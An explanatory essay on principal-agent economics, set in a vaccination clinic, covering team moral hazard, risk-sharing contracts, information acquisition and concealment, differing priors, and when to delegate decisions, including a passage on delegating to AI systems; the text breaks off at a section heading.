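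Suppose two nurses each add to output by an amount equal to their effort, at the usual cost of half its square. The efficient effort is 1 each, which gives a surplus of 1. If they divide output equally, each receives half of what she adds, so each works at 1/2 and the surplus is 0.75. These are the same fractions of the efficient effort and surplus as for the director and the manager, because in both cases the person working holds half of the joint stake in the result. With ten nurses, each would work at a tenth of the efficient level and the group would get only 19 per cent of the possible surplus.

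Commitment to the clinic's work doesn't change these proportions if everyone's satisfaction counts. If the two nurses each also value every unit of output at m, a unit is worth 1 + 2m to the pair, while each takes account of 1/2 + m, which is still exactly half. (If they valued output only for the patients' sake, and one counted the patients' benefit once, commitment would narrow the gap, as it did for the manager.)

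The charity can solve this problem by not dividing all the output between the nurses. For example, it could promise each nurse 0.75 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise, and keep the remaining 0.5. A nurse who slacked would save at most 0.5 in effort and lose 0.75 in pay, so neither slacks if she expects the other to work. On this account, a team needs an outsider mainly to take the money when the team falls short, and less to monitor its members.

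That arrangement also has weaknesses. If each nurse expects the other to idle, both will idle, because reaching 2 alone would cost 2 in effort. The charity, as the outsider, may also profit if the nurses fail. If one nurse idles, output is 1 and the charity keeps all of it, so it gains 0.5 while she loses only 0.25. A cynical charity could therefore bribe her to stay at home. A charity that valued the vaccinations for their own sake would be less tempted, so here a shared goal helps through its effect on the principal.

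*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) uses professional cycling to illustrate that group rewards and punishments are a simple remedy only when hidden effort is the sole problem. On race day, riders know things about their own condition that the team's management does not. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his team had worked for a leader who was unwell while he himself was strong.

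Holmström's impossibility result also assumes that members don't mind risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that some rules that always share out all the output can achieve the first best if members dislike risk enough. The most effective is the "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one randomly chosen member when output is low and gives that member what the others lose. Members work to avoid this lottery, so nobody outside the group is needed. A clinic would probably struggle to recruit nurses on those terms.

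### Attitudes to risk

A manager with savings might still refuse to buy the project because he dislikes risk. Holmström's lecture gives a simple formula for how strong his incentive should then be. Output is effort plus random noise with variance σ², each unit of output is worth 1 to the director, and effort costs e²/2. If r measures how much he dislikes risk, the share of output that she should pay him is

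α = 1/(1 + rσ²).

If there is no noise or the agent is risk-neutral, the share is 1 and the agent works at the first-best level. If rσ² = 1, the share is one half.

Devotion lowers the best share for a manager with no wealth, but not for this manager. Suppose he also values each unit of output at m, and the noise affects him only through his pay. The same calculation still gives a best share of one half. His effort is 1/2 + m and the first best is 1 + m, so the gap stays at 1/2 and matters less as m grows. The director doesn't cut his share because she can collect her part of the gain through a lower fixed salary. The finding that devoted people should get smaller bonuses therefore depends on the assumption that they have no wealth.

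People with different attitudes to risk may also disagree over which project to choose. Robert Wilson (1968) studied syndicates, groups that make risky decisions together and share the proceeds. According to *A Survey of Agency Models of Organizations* (Levinthal, 1984), Wilson showed that members need compatible attitudes to risk as well as similar goals to agree on how to rank the possible outcomes.

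Ross worked out when a fee can bring a principal and an agent into agreement. Write w for the payoff, f for the part of it that goes to the agent, and U and G for the principal's and the agent's utility functions. They rank all gambles identically if

U(w − f) = k·G(f) + c

for some constants c and k, with k positive, because the two functions then differ only in their scale and starting point. Ross showed that a fee can satisfy this condition and also share the risk efficiently only if it is linear, meaning a fixed sum plus a constant fraction of the payoff. Both people must also belong to a particular family of utility functions. Risk tolerance, roughly the willingness to accept a gamble, must change with wealth along a straight line, and the line must have the same slope for both.

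In the simplest case, neither person's risk tolerance changes with wealth. Suppose the director's is 3 and the manager's is 1, so that their utilities are −exp(−x/3) and −exp(−x), where x is what each receives. If the director gets three quarters of the payoff w and the manager gets a quarter, both have utility −exp(−w/4), apart from a constant, and will agree about every gamble. *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1983) later corrected Wilson's main result by showing that when the members' beliefs differ, linear contracts are sufficient but not necessary for a syndicate to exist.

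The fee that makes the director and manager agree about gambles gives the manager little incentive to work hard. With a quarter of the payoff, he has a quarter of the financial incentive that he would have if he kept all of it. If the director's risk tolerance were 99 times his, as it might be for a large charity, his efficient share would be one per cent. Harris and Raviv (1979) separate the two problems. In Wilson's and Ross's models, the parties disagree only because their attitudes to risk differ. In most agency relationships, the agent would also prefer to work less, and the principal does not mind how hard he works as long as her share is the same.

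A bonus can even create a disagreement about risk. Suppose the director and the manager both want to vaccinate as many children as possible on average. One campaign would certainly reach 1,000 children, while another is equally likely to reach 2,500 or none. On a flat salary, the manager would choose the second campaign, as the director would. If the director paid him for each child vaccinated, he might well choose the first to protect his income.

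### Two objections to bonuses

So far the director has been able to see the result that matters, but much of a clinic's work is harder to measure, and a bonus for the part she can measure may draw effort away from the rest. Ghatak extends the model to two tasks, of which only one can earn a bonus. Suppose a manager values both at m = 0.4, and work on either makes the other more tiring (the cost is half the sum of the squared efforts, plus half their product). With no bonus he puts about 0.27 into each. A bonus of 0.2 for the measured task doubles his effort there to 0.53 and halves his effort on the other to 0.13. Holmström describes how teachers and principals in Atlanta, under pressure to raise test scores, corrected pupils' answers; investigators found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. He recommends keeping financial incentives weak even for work that is easy to measure,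 and relying more on rules and job design. This helps explain why so many employees receive fixed wages, a puzzle that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) raised in *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*. It also makes a committed manager more valuable, since he does some of the unmeasured work without being paid for it. But if the director also values each task at 0.4, a flat salary again gets her only half of the first-best effort on both.

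The other objection is that pay may change m itself. Besley and Ghatak's 2005 model takes motivation as given. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, argue that a reward makes both other people and the person himself doubt why he is doing a good deed, so he gets less satisfaction from it. In the table, a manager with m = 0.2 receives a bonus of 0.1 and works at 0.3. If the bonus lowered m to 0.15, he would work at 0.25, which is still more than the 0.2 he would do unpaid. If it lowered m to 0.05, he would work at 0.15, which is less than he would do unpaid. This loss of motivation is an argument against bonuses only when it outweighs their direct effect, and Ghatak notes that pay and motivation can also reinforce each other. His best-known example of the loss is a daycare centre where parents came later after the introduction of a fine for lateness, but a fine on parents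 is very different from a bonus for a committed employee. The objection makes no difference where the manager cares as much as the director does and has no better offer, because she would not pay him a bonus anyway.

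## Will an agent who shares the goal find things out and report them?

Part of a clinic manager's work is finding things out, such as which villages have the most unvaccinated children, or why mothers have stopped bringing them. If he wants the clinic to succeed but bears the burden of the research alone, he will do too little of it, just as he made too few visits. He may also have reasons to withhold what he learns, even from people who want exactly the same result.

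### Research under a boss who can overrule

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study a principal and an agent who must choose one of several projects that look alike at the start. Some would do real harm, so someone who has learned nothing does better to propose none than to pick one at random. The principal's favourite is worth B to her, and the agent's is worth b to him. She can expect αB from his favourite, and he can expect βb from hers. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the two people's interests coincide, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. When α = β = 1, each is perfectly happy with the other's choice.

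The agent learns the value of every project with probability e, and otherwise learns nothing. A higher e costs him more effort. The principal does her own research and succeeds with probability E, also at a private cost. If she has the right to decide, their payoffs are

u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − her cost

u_A = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − his cost.

When her research succeeds, she picks her favourite. When it fails and his succeeds, she approves whatever he proposes, since αB is better than nothing. Aghion and Tirole say he then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

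His research therefore matters only when hers fails. The marginal value of e to him is (1 − E)b, so the more she investigates, the less he does. Closer monitoring ordinarily makes an agent behave better when both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement. But here nobody knows the right project until someone has done the research, and her checking makes his research less useful.

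Suppose B = b = 0.6 and each person's cost is half the square of his or her probability of learning. With α = β = 1/2, the manager learns the answer with probability 0.29 and the director with probability 0.51. If she gives him the decision, his probability rises to 0.51 and hers falls to 0.29. He works harder because she can no longer overrule him, but he also carries out projects that she would have replaced. Her payoff falls slightly, from 0.22 to 0.20, so she should keep the decision. If she would be nearly as happy with his choice as with her own (α = 0.8) while he would get little from hers (β = 0.2), giving him the decision would raise her payoff from 0.26 to 0.31.

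When α = β = 1, the two always prefer the same project, so it makes no difference who decides. Each learns the answer with probability 0.375, which leaves a 39 per cent chance that neither does. Both stop too early, partly because the other may find the answer and partly because the answer is worth 1.2 to them together but each counts only his own 0.6. They would do best if one researched the question until he was certain and the other did nothing, which would raise their joint payoff from 0.59 to 0.7.

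The director would gain in this case from being too busy to investigate. If the manager knew that she would do no research, his own probability of learning the answer would rise to 0.6, and she would get 0.36 without any effort, compared with about 0.30 now. But he wouldn't believe a promise to stay out of it, because he knows that even if he worked at 0.6, she would still gain by doing a little research herself. Aghion and Tirole suggest giving her more subordinates than she can properly supervise, so that she has no time to investigate even if she is tempted to. A reputation for intervening only in important matters can also protect a subordinate's initiative, as can an urgent deadline. Paying him a bonus tied to her favourite project gives him more reason to do the research and leaves her less to gain from overruling him, since she pays him part of the benefit.

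The director's right to overrule can also stop the manager from passing on what he already knows. Say he has a list of villages that would make her own research a little easier. He gets βb if her research succeeds, and b with probability e if it doesn't, so he gives her the list only if β is greater than e. He would hand it over in the example with β = 1/2, where e is 0.29, but keep it with β = 0.2, where e is 0.34. If he had the right to decide, he would always want her to have the list, since her research would then affect the choice only when his own had failed. With complete congruence, β is 1, so he no longer has this reason to withhold it.

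### Committees that agree and still know too little

Committee members who all want the right decision may leave the research to one another. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, explains that information is a public good in a committee of identical members, so they gather less of it than would be best for all of them.

Suppose two inspectors can each test a well that is as likely to be contaminated as clean. Each test is right three times in four. Leaving a contaminated well open does damage of 100 and closing a clean one does damage of 120, and the director and both inspectors each count this damage in full. With one test, the expected damage is 27.5. With two, the best rule is to close the well only if both find contamination, and the expected damage falls to 25.6. The second test therefore reduces expected damage by 1.9 for each of the three people, or 5.6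 altogether. If an inspector considers the time and trouble of running it as bad as 4 of damage, the test is worth doing for the group, but he won't do it because he counts only his own gain of 1.9.

Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, give the general condition. Suppose committee members get the same payoff from the decision, bear the cost of gathering their own evidence, and cannot see whether the others have gathered any. If the committee makes the best use of the evidence, all members will gather some only if the last piece raises that payoff by at least what it costs the member who gathers it.

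Their remedy is to make slightly worse use of the evidence on purpose. When the two tests disagree, the best decision is to leave the well open, but the director announces that she will close it 7.5 per cent of the time. An inspector who skips his test does best to report contamination. Under the old rule, this left the decision to his colleague's test and increased the expected damage by only 1.9. Under the new rule, his invented report will sometimes close a well that his colleague has correctly found to be clean. Skipping the test now increases the expected damage by slightly more than 4, which is enough to make him do it. The expected damage is then 25.9, a little worse than the ideal 25.6 but clearly better than the 27.5 that results when he skips the test under the old rule.

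The director must be able to commit to this rule, because once two tests disagree, all three people would rather leave the well open. Gerardi and Yariv prove that, outside some special cases, the best rule wastes some evidence if gathering evidence takes little enough effort and more people could serve on the committee than would gather evidence under the efficient rule. If gathering evidence takes more effort, the waste may not be worthwhile. In one of their numerical cases, where each member's evidence is right 85 per cent of the time, three members who simply follow the evidence do best however many others are available. If a director can see who has done the research, a large committee needs no such waste. She can threaten to decide against the evidence if anyone skips the work, and she never has to carry out the threat.

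Enlarging the committee does not reliably help either. In *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada let identical people choose how accurate their information will be, and find that a small committee has the best chance of choosing correctly, whether or not the cost of information is private. Voting rules also matter. Persico finds that requiring near-unanimity to overturn the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough.

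Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, finds that for a given voting rule, a more polarised committee acquires more information. A designer who could choose both the members and the rule would require unanimity and appoint one moderately biased member to cast the decisive vote, along with extreme opponents to supply information. Like-mindedness may therefore be a disadvantage when the main problem is getting members to do the research.

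### Hiding bad news from a partner

So far the committee members have had no reason to lie about what they found, but they do have one if they must also carry out the decision. In *Decision making and implementation in teams*, Blanes i Vidal and Möller (2008) study a team whose members choose a project together and then each put effort into it. The members all want the most productive project and would agree on which it was if they had the same information.

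Suppose two partners run a vaccination business and split the revenue equally. The revenue is p(e₁ + e₂), where p is the project's quality and e₁ and e₂ are the partners' efforts. Effort eᵢ costs partner i eᵢ²/2. They have always favoured project A. One of them now learns that A's quality is only 5 and that the alternative, B, has a quality of 6. The other is almost sure that A's quality is 10.

Each partner receives half of the revenue he adds, so he sets his effort at half the quality he expects. If the informed partner says nothing, they continue with A, where his colleague chooses an effort of 5 and he chooses 2.5. If he shows his colleague the evidence, they switch to B and both choose an effort of 3.

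| | Informed partner's effort | Other partner's effort | Informed partner's payoff | Other partner's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal and work on A | 2.5 | 5 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 21.9 |
| Disclose and work on B | 3 | 3 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 27 |

He conceals the evidence, although their combined payoff would be higher if he disclosed it. Blanes i Vidal and Möller explain his choice by comparing two gains. If both partners knew the truth about A but had to work on it anyway, each would get 9.4. Switching to B would add 4.1 to this, which is the value of adaptation. Leaving his colleague too optimistic about A would add 6.3, the value of motivation. He conceals the evidence because the second gain is larger. He would disclose it if B had a quality of 6.5 or more.

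Some concealment helps the pair, because both partners would work too little if they knew the truth, like the two nurses who divided their output equally. The efficient effort on a project of quality 5 is 5, which is what the deceived partner supplies. If B's quality were 5.2, their total payoff would be about 20.3 with disclosure and 21.9 without it. Concealment hurts them only when B's quality is above about 5.4. Between 5.4 and 6.5, the informed partner keeps quiet even though disclosure would make the pair better off. Blanes i Vidal and Möller show more generally that members want to conceal more than is good for the team, unless each one's effort makes the others' effort much more productive.

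Good news about A doesn't cause this problem, because it encourages the colleague and doesn't change the choice of project. A colleague who understands this will treat silence as a slightly bad sign, but he will hardly work less if he was already almost sure of A. The temptation to conceal bad news is strongest when everyone expects the others to be candid, because silence is then most reassuring.

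Blanes i Vidal and Möller cite George W. Bush's admission that throughout 2006 he kept his public assessments of the Iraq war upbeat to protect the morale of the troops, while privately aware that failure was becoming more likely. They also suggest that the companies behind Iridium, a satellite telephone venture, hid bad news about demand from each other to keep up their partners' research. These are illustrations and don't test the theory. A president or a company may have many other reasons to hide bad news. (Laboratory groups also fail to pool what their members know, even without a project to carry out afterwards.)

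### Getting the bad news out

The partners could let an outsider choose the project, on the understanding that she will pick B unless somebody shows her evidence for A. Hiding evidence against A would then no longer keep the team working on A. But when nobody has evidence, the team would work on B even though everyone expects A to be better. Blanes i Vidal and Möller therefore recommend letting the outsider decide only some of the time, at random. If the uninformed partner would expect B to have a quality of 4, the outsider would need to decide about 42 per cent of the time to make disclosure worthwhile.

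Paying a partner to report bad news is cheaper. Suppose the partners agree in advance that whoever produces evidence against A will get 2.2 from the other. The informed partner then gets 15.7 by disclosing, slightly more than he gets by concealing, and his colleague is left with 11.3 instead of 6.3. But the colleague gets only 13.5 from working on B, and he would leave the team rather than pay more than that. If he had believed that A's quality was above about 19, even a payment of 13.5 would not be enough to get the informed partner to disclose. The scheme also needs evidence that the colleague can check, since otherwise people could invent bad news for money.

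In a later version of the paper, Blanes i Vidal and Möller (2013) find that the best possible contract rewards dissent when motivation matters a great deal. This contract achieves the first best only for some combinations of project quality and effort, because partners without savings can lose no more than their share. If a partner who stayed silent could lose enough money whenever his colleague produced the same evidence, both would always disclose.

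Larger teams find it harder to share bad news if the members receive fixed shares. In the example, with ten equal partners instead of two, nobody would disclose the evidence unless B's quality were at least about 7.0, because silence now keeps nine others working. In the 2013 version, a larger team can make disclosure more likely when the contract rewards unwelcome evidence, because somebody else is more likely to have the same evidence and hiding it is less likely to succeed. But in *Team adaptation*, Vidal and Möller (2016) find that improving a team's combined information can reduce communication, and that the team may eventually become "locked-in" to the status quo.

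How the partners divide the revenue also affects their candour. Someone who finds work easy and receives a large share does much of the team's work himself, so he gains less from keeping his colleagues hopeful. The 2008 version therefore recommends larger shares for members who find effort harder, whereas the usual advice is to give the strongest incentives to those who find it easiest. The later version lets shares depend on the project and gives the less productive member a smaller share of A's revenue. Both arrangements reduce the temptation to mislead for the weaker member, who has more to gain from his colleague's misplaced enthusiasm.

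*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* offers a more complete solution for partners who work together repeatedly and can see each other's effort. In the example, the informed partner ignores his colleague's cost of 12.5 from working on A. Suppose the partners pay each other bonuses so that each bears half of their combined effort costs as well as receiving half of the revenue. Concealment would then give the informed partner half of 21.9, or 10.9, and he would do better to disclose. They could also agree on the efficient effort of 6 each on B, which would give each of them 18. Neither would break the agreement if future cooperation were valuable enough. But if the private information is each partner's own cost of effort, they can achieve the first best only with an outsider who can put money in or take it out.

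If no contract achieves the first best, the partners have to accept some distortion, and Blanes i Vidal and Möller identify three. When nobody produces evidence, the contract can give one partner all the revenue, so that the other has no reason to work and silence cannot motivate him. It can instead choose B without evidence, as the outsider did. Or a go-between can hear the bad news in confidence and keep the team on A without ever telling the uninformed partner. This third arrangement, which makes concealment part of the contract, is the best of the three when motivation matters most. The published version, Blanes i Vidal and Möller (2016), *Project selection and execution in teams*, calls the resulting preference for the old project a "motivational bias".

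### When the principal holds something back

A director who wants her manager to make good decisions may also have a reason to tell him less than she knows. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study a principal who supplies information to an agent. Both want the agent to decide well, but only he bears the effort of taking the information in, and he can ignore some of it. The paper proves that full disclosure is always best if and only if there is just one issue.

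If a well is either contaminated or clean, the manager can use the evidence only to tell these two possibilities apart. He may stop reading before the director would like, but hiding some of the pages won't make him read the rest more carefully. When there are more than two possibilities, he also chooses which differences to learn about, and he may focus on ones that matter less to her. She can sometimes redirect his attention by restricting the evidence available to him.

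*Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) illustrates this with a teacher preparing a student for an exam set by someone else. The right answer θ to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can qualify his answer, so his response a may be any number between −1 and 1, and he scores 4 − (a − θ)². The teacher cares only about the student's score. The student also cares about the effort of learning, which lowers his payoff by κ times the squared distance between his beliefs before and after. A belief here is a list of the probabilities of the three answers.

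Suppose the three answers are equally common and κ = 0.6. In this model, a distinction is worth learning only if the square of the change it makes to the student's response exceeds κ times the squared distance between the two beliefs, which here is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Telling a true statement from an uncertain one would change his response by 1, and the square of that is 1, so he doesn't learn to do it. Telling true from false changes his response by 2, and the square of that is 4, so he does. If the teacher explains everything accurately, the student therefore learns only whether each statement leans towards true or false. He sorts the uncertain statements into the two groups at random, answers 2/3 or −2/3, and scores 3.78 on average.

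Now suppose the teacher presents 7 per cent of the true and false statements as uncertain, and the student knows this. The "uncertain" group now contains a few true and false statements, so his belief about it is closer to his beliefs about the other two. The squared distance falls from 2 to about 1.65, and the effort of telling the groups apart falls from 1.2 to 0.99. This is less than the benefit, which is still 1, so he now learns to separate all three. He loses a point on each statement she presents wrongly, but his average score rises to 3.95.

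Lipnowski and colleagues call this downplaying, and it is the best policy when attention takes fairly little effort, but still too much for the student to learn everything. When attention takes more effort, the teacher should exaggerate, giving only the positive or only the negative side of an uncertain question. If κ were 0.5 or less, the student would take everything in, so she should present it all accurately. She therefore needs to know how much effort attention takes him, and no single policy would suit every student in a mixed class.

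The student gets a better mark but is worse off by his own reckoning. When the teacher explained everything, he could have sorted the statements into the same three groups, but decided it wasn't worth the effort. A teacher who gave the student's effort the same weight as he does would explain everything and accept the 3.78.

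## What if the two want the same thing but believe different things?

The director favours touring the villages and the manager would rather keep the station open late, though they may share every aim and hide nothing from each other. Whether a conversation can settle their disagreement depends on where their opinions came from.

### Evidence and priors

Suppose neither had an opinion until each ran a small survey, and each survey had a two in three chance of pointing to the better plan. Hers favoured touring and his favoured the station, so she gives touring a 2/3 probability of being better and he gives it 1/3. When they compare results, the surveys cancel out and both arrive at 1/2. He doesn't need to see her survey if he knows that she started without an opinion, because he can work out what she found from how confident she is now.

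Now suppose that nobody has run a survey, and that she gives touring 80 per cent while he gives it 20. These are differing priors. Van den Steen (2008), in *Authority versus Persuasion*, assumes that two such people do not change their minds when they meet, but accept that people sometimes disagree.

Hirsch (2016), in *Why political disagreements over how the world works may be easier to solve...*, notes that economists and political scientists usually rule out such differences in belief, because they think rational people who have shared their information ought to agree. But there is some evidence that these differences exist. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, cite a finding by Patton and Timmermann that differences in prior beliefs are an important reason why forecasts of growth and inflation differ.

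People with different priors can't reach agreement just by talking, but they can still learn from the same new evidence. Another survey of the same quality would double the odds on whichever plan it favoured. If it favoured touring, her confidence in touring would rise from 80 to 89 per cent and his from 20 to 33. Three such surveys favouring touring would raise his to 67 per cent.

Each also expects the next survey to support their own view. She puts the chance that it will favour touring at 60 per cent, and he puts it at 40. She therefore expects his confidence in touring to rise from 20 to 24 per cent on average, while he expects hers to fall from 80 to 76. Each may be willing to pay for the survey in the hope of persuading the other.

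In practice, people often have both a prior and some private evidence, and then a shared goal no longer guarantees honest reports. Van den Steen points out that they will want to pass on evidence that confirms their view and hide evidence that contradicts it. If the manager finds a survey that favours touring, he may well consider it a fluke that would mislead the director, and withhold it because he thinks that is best for the clinic.

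### Leaving every decision to the agent

If the director can't persuade the manager, she has to choose how many decisions to leave to him. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proves an exact condition for leaving him all of them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses that condition to study when people should delegate decisions to AI systems.

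In their set-up, the principal and agent value every outcome identically. A decision problem is a list of options, each of which has a payoff that depends on the state of the world. If the principal delegates, the agent picks the option with the highest expected payoff according to his own beliefs, which she may not know in advance. Write E_P for her expectations and E_A for his. She totally trusts him if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

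E_P[X | E_A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

Total trust means that if she learned only that he expected X to be at least t, she would expect X to be at least t as well. The theorem is that she does at least as well by delegating as by choosing for herself, in every decision problem, if and only if she totally trusts him.

No condition weaker than total trust would be enough. Suppose total trust fails for some X and t, and offer the pair a choice between X and a certain payment of t. He takes X whenever he expects it to be worth at least t, but on learning that he expects this, she would expect X to be worth less than t. She would do better to take the payment herself. Total trust is also sufficient. With two options, A and B, let X be A minus B. If she totally trusts him, then whenever he thinks A is at least as good as B, she would think so too on learning of it. The theorem extends this to any number of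 options.

A manager can fail the test without being lazy or dishonest. Suppose a lorry must bring supplies each week by the north or south road, and the rains have closed one of them. The director has no idea which. The manager picks the open road 60 per cent of the time, but he is always 95 per cent sure he is right. A delivery is worth 1 and a stranded lorry is worth −1. The director would expect 0 from tossing a coin and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from leaving the choice to him. His overconfidence does no harm here, because he would choose the same road if he were only 60 per cent sure.

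Next week the lorry is to carry refrigerated vaccine. A delivery is again worth 1, but if the lorry is stranded, the vaccine spoils and they lose 4. Keeping the lorry at the depot is worth 0. The manager expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 from sending the lorry, so he sends it. The director expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1 and would have kept it at the depot. She does not totally trust him, because she still expects −1 after learning that he expects 0.75. He would send a load if the possible loss was up to 19 times the gain, whereas she would send it only if the loss was at most 1.5 times the gain.

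### Leaving only some decisions

The director can avoid this loss if she lets the manager choose the road but decides for herself whether the lorry goes. To let him choose the road, she only needs to believe that he picks the right one more often than she would. She would also need to believe that he is about as reliable as he thinks he is before letting him decide whether the lorry goes.

If she can't separate the two decisions, she should still leave everything to him as long as more than five trips in six are ordinary, because she gains 0.2 on each ordinary trip and loses 1 on each load of vaccine. Herrmann and colleagues make the general point that delegation only has to benefit the principal on average, over the decisions that are likely to come up. They add that delegating may change which decisions come up. Once the manager controls the lorry, for instance, neighbouring clinics may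 start asking him to carry their vaccine, which would lower her average gain.

A director can also rely on someone whose probabilities she would not adopt. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a slightly overconfident forecaster. When she forecasts a 75 per cent chance of rain, the best estimate is 70. Suppose she makes that forecast on half the days, and on the other half she says 95 per cent and it always rains. Anyone who had to bet on the weather without hearing the forecast would do at least as well by letting her decide, whatever the stakes, because her caution on the wettest days makes up for her overconfidence on the others. This would not work if she never said more than 75 per cent. The post adds that hearing the forecast and correcting 75 per cent to 70 would be better still, so even a clearly inferior judge may have something to contribute.

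Herrmann and colleagues give an example with an underconfident agent. The principal thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. She will be able to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The agent always puts the chance of rain at 60 or 40 per cent, but the principal believes that it always rains when he says 60 and never when he says 40. She should let him decide whether to buy, whatever the price. At a price of 0.9 he will always refuse, but she would also refuse without his forecast.

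She still disagrees with him, and the disagreement would matter if the options included a standing order to buy at 0.9 whenever he says 60 per cent. She would expect to gain from that order, and he would reject it. This explains why few directors could meet the condition for delegating every decision to anyone. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the agent knows his own beliefs and values and the range of decisions is wide enough, she can leave all of them to him only if she would rank the options as he does once she knew what he believed and valued.

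### When motivation leads to disobedience

Suppose the director keeps the decision and orders the manager to tour the villages. The clinic's year has a 2/3 chance of success under the right plan and a 1/3 chance under the wrong one. The manager is 80 per cent sure that staying at the station is right, so he thinks disobeying would raise the chance of success by (0.8 − 0.2)/3 = 0.2. Touring is no burden to him, and disobeying would cost him 6 (in thousands of dollars, as before) through a reprimand and poorer prospects. He therefore obeys as long as success is worth less than 30 to him.

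A manager who values success at 24 will therefore obey, because he expects to gain only 4.8 by following his own plan. If the director then offers him a bonus of 10 for a successful year, success is worth 34 to him and the gain he expects from his own plan rises to 6.8, so he stays at the station. If the director is 90 per cent sure that touring is the better plan, she thinks the bonus has cut the chance of success from 63 to 37 per cent.

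The tired manager in the first example agreed that the visits worked but found them a burden of 10, and he made them once his stake reached 30. The manager in this example, who disagrees about the visits, stops making them once his stake passes 30. A bonus makes both managers care more about the result. This gets the first manager to make the visits because he was weighing the result against his comfort. The second was weighing it against the trouble of disobeying, so the bonus makes him more willing to disobey.

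Van den Steen (2005), in *Too Motivated?*, draws several conclusions from this mechanism. Employees who work under orders should have weak performance pay. Those who care deeply about the work are more likely to disobey, so a firm that employs them must find other ways to coordinate, and it may do best to look for people who care less. Paying people according to the boss's judgement of what they did may also be better than paying for results, even if everyone can measure the results perfectly. In the example, a payment of 1 for making the tours, regardless of the outcome, would be enough to get the manager to resume them.

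This fits poorly with the standard model of motivated agents, in which the director always gains from a more devoted manager. But the bonus does harm only if the director is right about touring. An outsider who found the two plans equally plausible would have no reason to object to the disobedience. Van den Steen also shows that stronger intrinsic motivation can lower everyone's expected utility, as measured by each person's own beliefs. This could happen if, for example, the director could not rely on the manager to follow the agreed plan and so abandoned a programme they both valued.

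### Orders, persuasion and effort

A manager who obeys may still put little work into a plan he thinks is wrong. Van den Steen (2007), in *The Limits of Authority*, argues that delegation motivates an agent because he thinks his own decisions are better than the principal's, and so expects his effort to achieve more when he carries them out.

Suppose the right plan succeeds with a probability equal to the manager's effort e, and the wrong plan always fails. Success is worth 1 to him, and effort reduces his payoff by e²/2. He therefore chooses effort equal to his confidence in the plan, which is 0.8 for his own and 0.2 for the director's. If she is 70 per cent sure of her plan and orders him to follow it, she expects success with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If she lets him follow his own, she expects 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so she should let him, even though she thinks his plan is probably wrong.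 In this example, she should delegate whenever he is more confident in his plan than she is in hers.

She could also try to persuade him first with a survey that is right two times in three. A favourable result would raise his confidence in her plan to 1/3, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 1/9. The survey would not change her mind. The table shows the chance of success as she sees it.

| Director's confidence in her plan | Order him to follow it | Run the survey, then order him | Let him follow his own |
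|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14% | 18% | 24% |
| 90% | 18% | 23% | 8% |

A more confident director gains more from the survey because she is surer it will support her view. Van den Steen's 2008 paper finds that principals use persuasion more when the agent's effort matters more. They also rely more on persuasion alone when the agent has a larger stake in the result, since there is little point in persuading someone who doesn't care about it.

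Persuasion can make an order either more or less effective. The manager discussed earlier loses 6 by disobeying. With a stake of 34 he disobeys, but if a survey favoured touring, he would be only 67 per cent sure of his own plan. Disobeying would then gain him only 3.8, so he would obey. He would still prefer the station, so the survey would not be enough without the order. With a stake of 24 he already obeys. If the director tried to convince him with a survey and it went against touring, he would become 89 per cent sure of his own plan. Disobeying would then gain him 6.2, so he would stop obeying.

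All this assumes that effort is worth more on a good plan than on a bad one. The opposite can be true of corrective effort, such as noticing that a plan is going wrong and repairing it. Suppose the right plan always succeeds and the wrong one succeeds only if the manager rescues it, with a probability equal to his effort. He will then choose an effort of 0.8 on the director's plan, because he expects it to need rescuing, and only 0.2 on his own. If the director is 70 per cent confident in her plan, she will expect a 94 per cent chance of success if she imposes it and a 44 per cent chance if she lets him follow his own. Van den Steen thinks effort to carry out a plan is more common than corrective effort, but acknowledges that the two may be hard to tell apart in practice.

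Delegation also makes it harder to coordinate decisions. Suppose two neighbouring districts each need a vaccination schedule, and families often move between them. The right schedule is worth 10 more than the wrong one. The manager is 80 per cent sure that the director has introduced the wrong schedule next door, so he expects to gain 6 by using his own (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). If matching the neighbouring district is worth less than 6 to him, he will not do it unless the director makes him.

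A larger share in the results would not change his mind, because doubling his stake would double both the value he puts on matching and the value he puts on the schedule he thinks is better. It would help if he disliked her schedule only because it was inconvenient, since the inconvenience would stay the same while the value of matching rose. This fits Van den Steen's finding that, when people have differing priors, firms must rely more on authority and less on incentives to coordinate them. He also finds that the principal actively enforces her decisions only when the need for coordination is moderate. Presumably, enforcement isn't worth the trouble when the need is slight, and people comply without it when the need is great.

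A director who wants both effort and coordination can try to employ people who already agree with her. Van den Steen describes a strong culture, in the sense of shared beliefs, as one way to relax the conflict, though a costly one. (It may also mean less research, since an agent with a different opinion can have more reason to investigate.)

### Letting him fail

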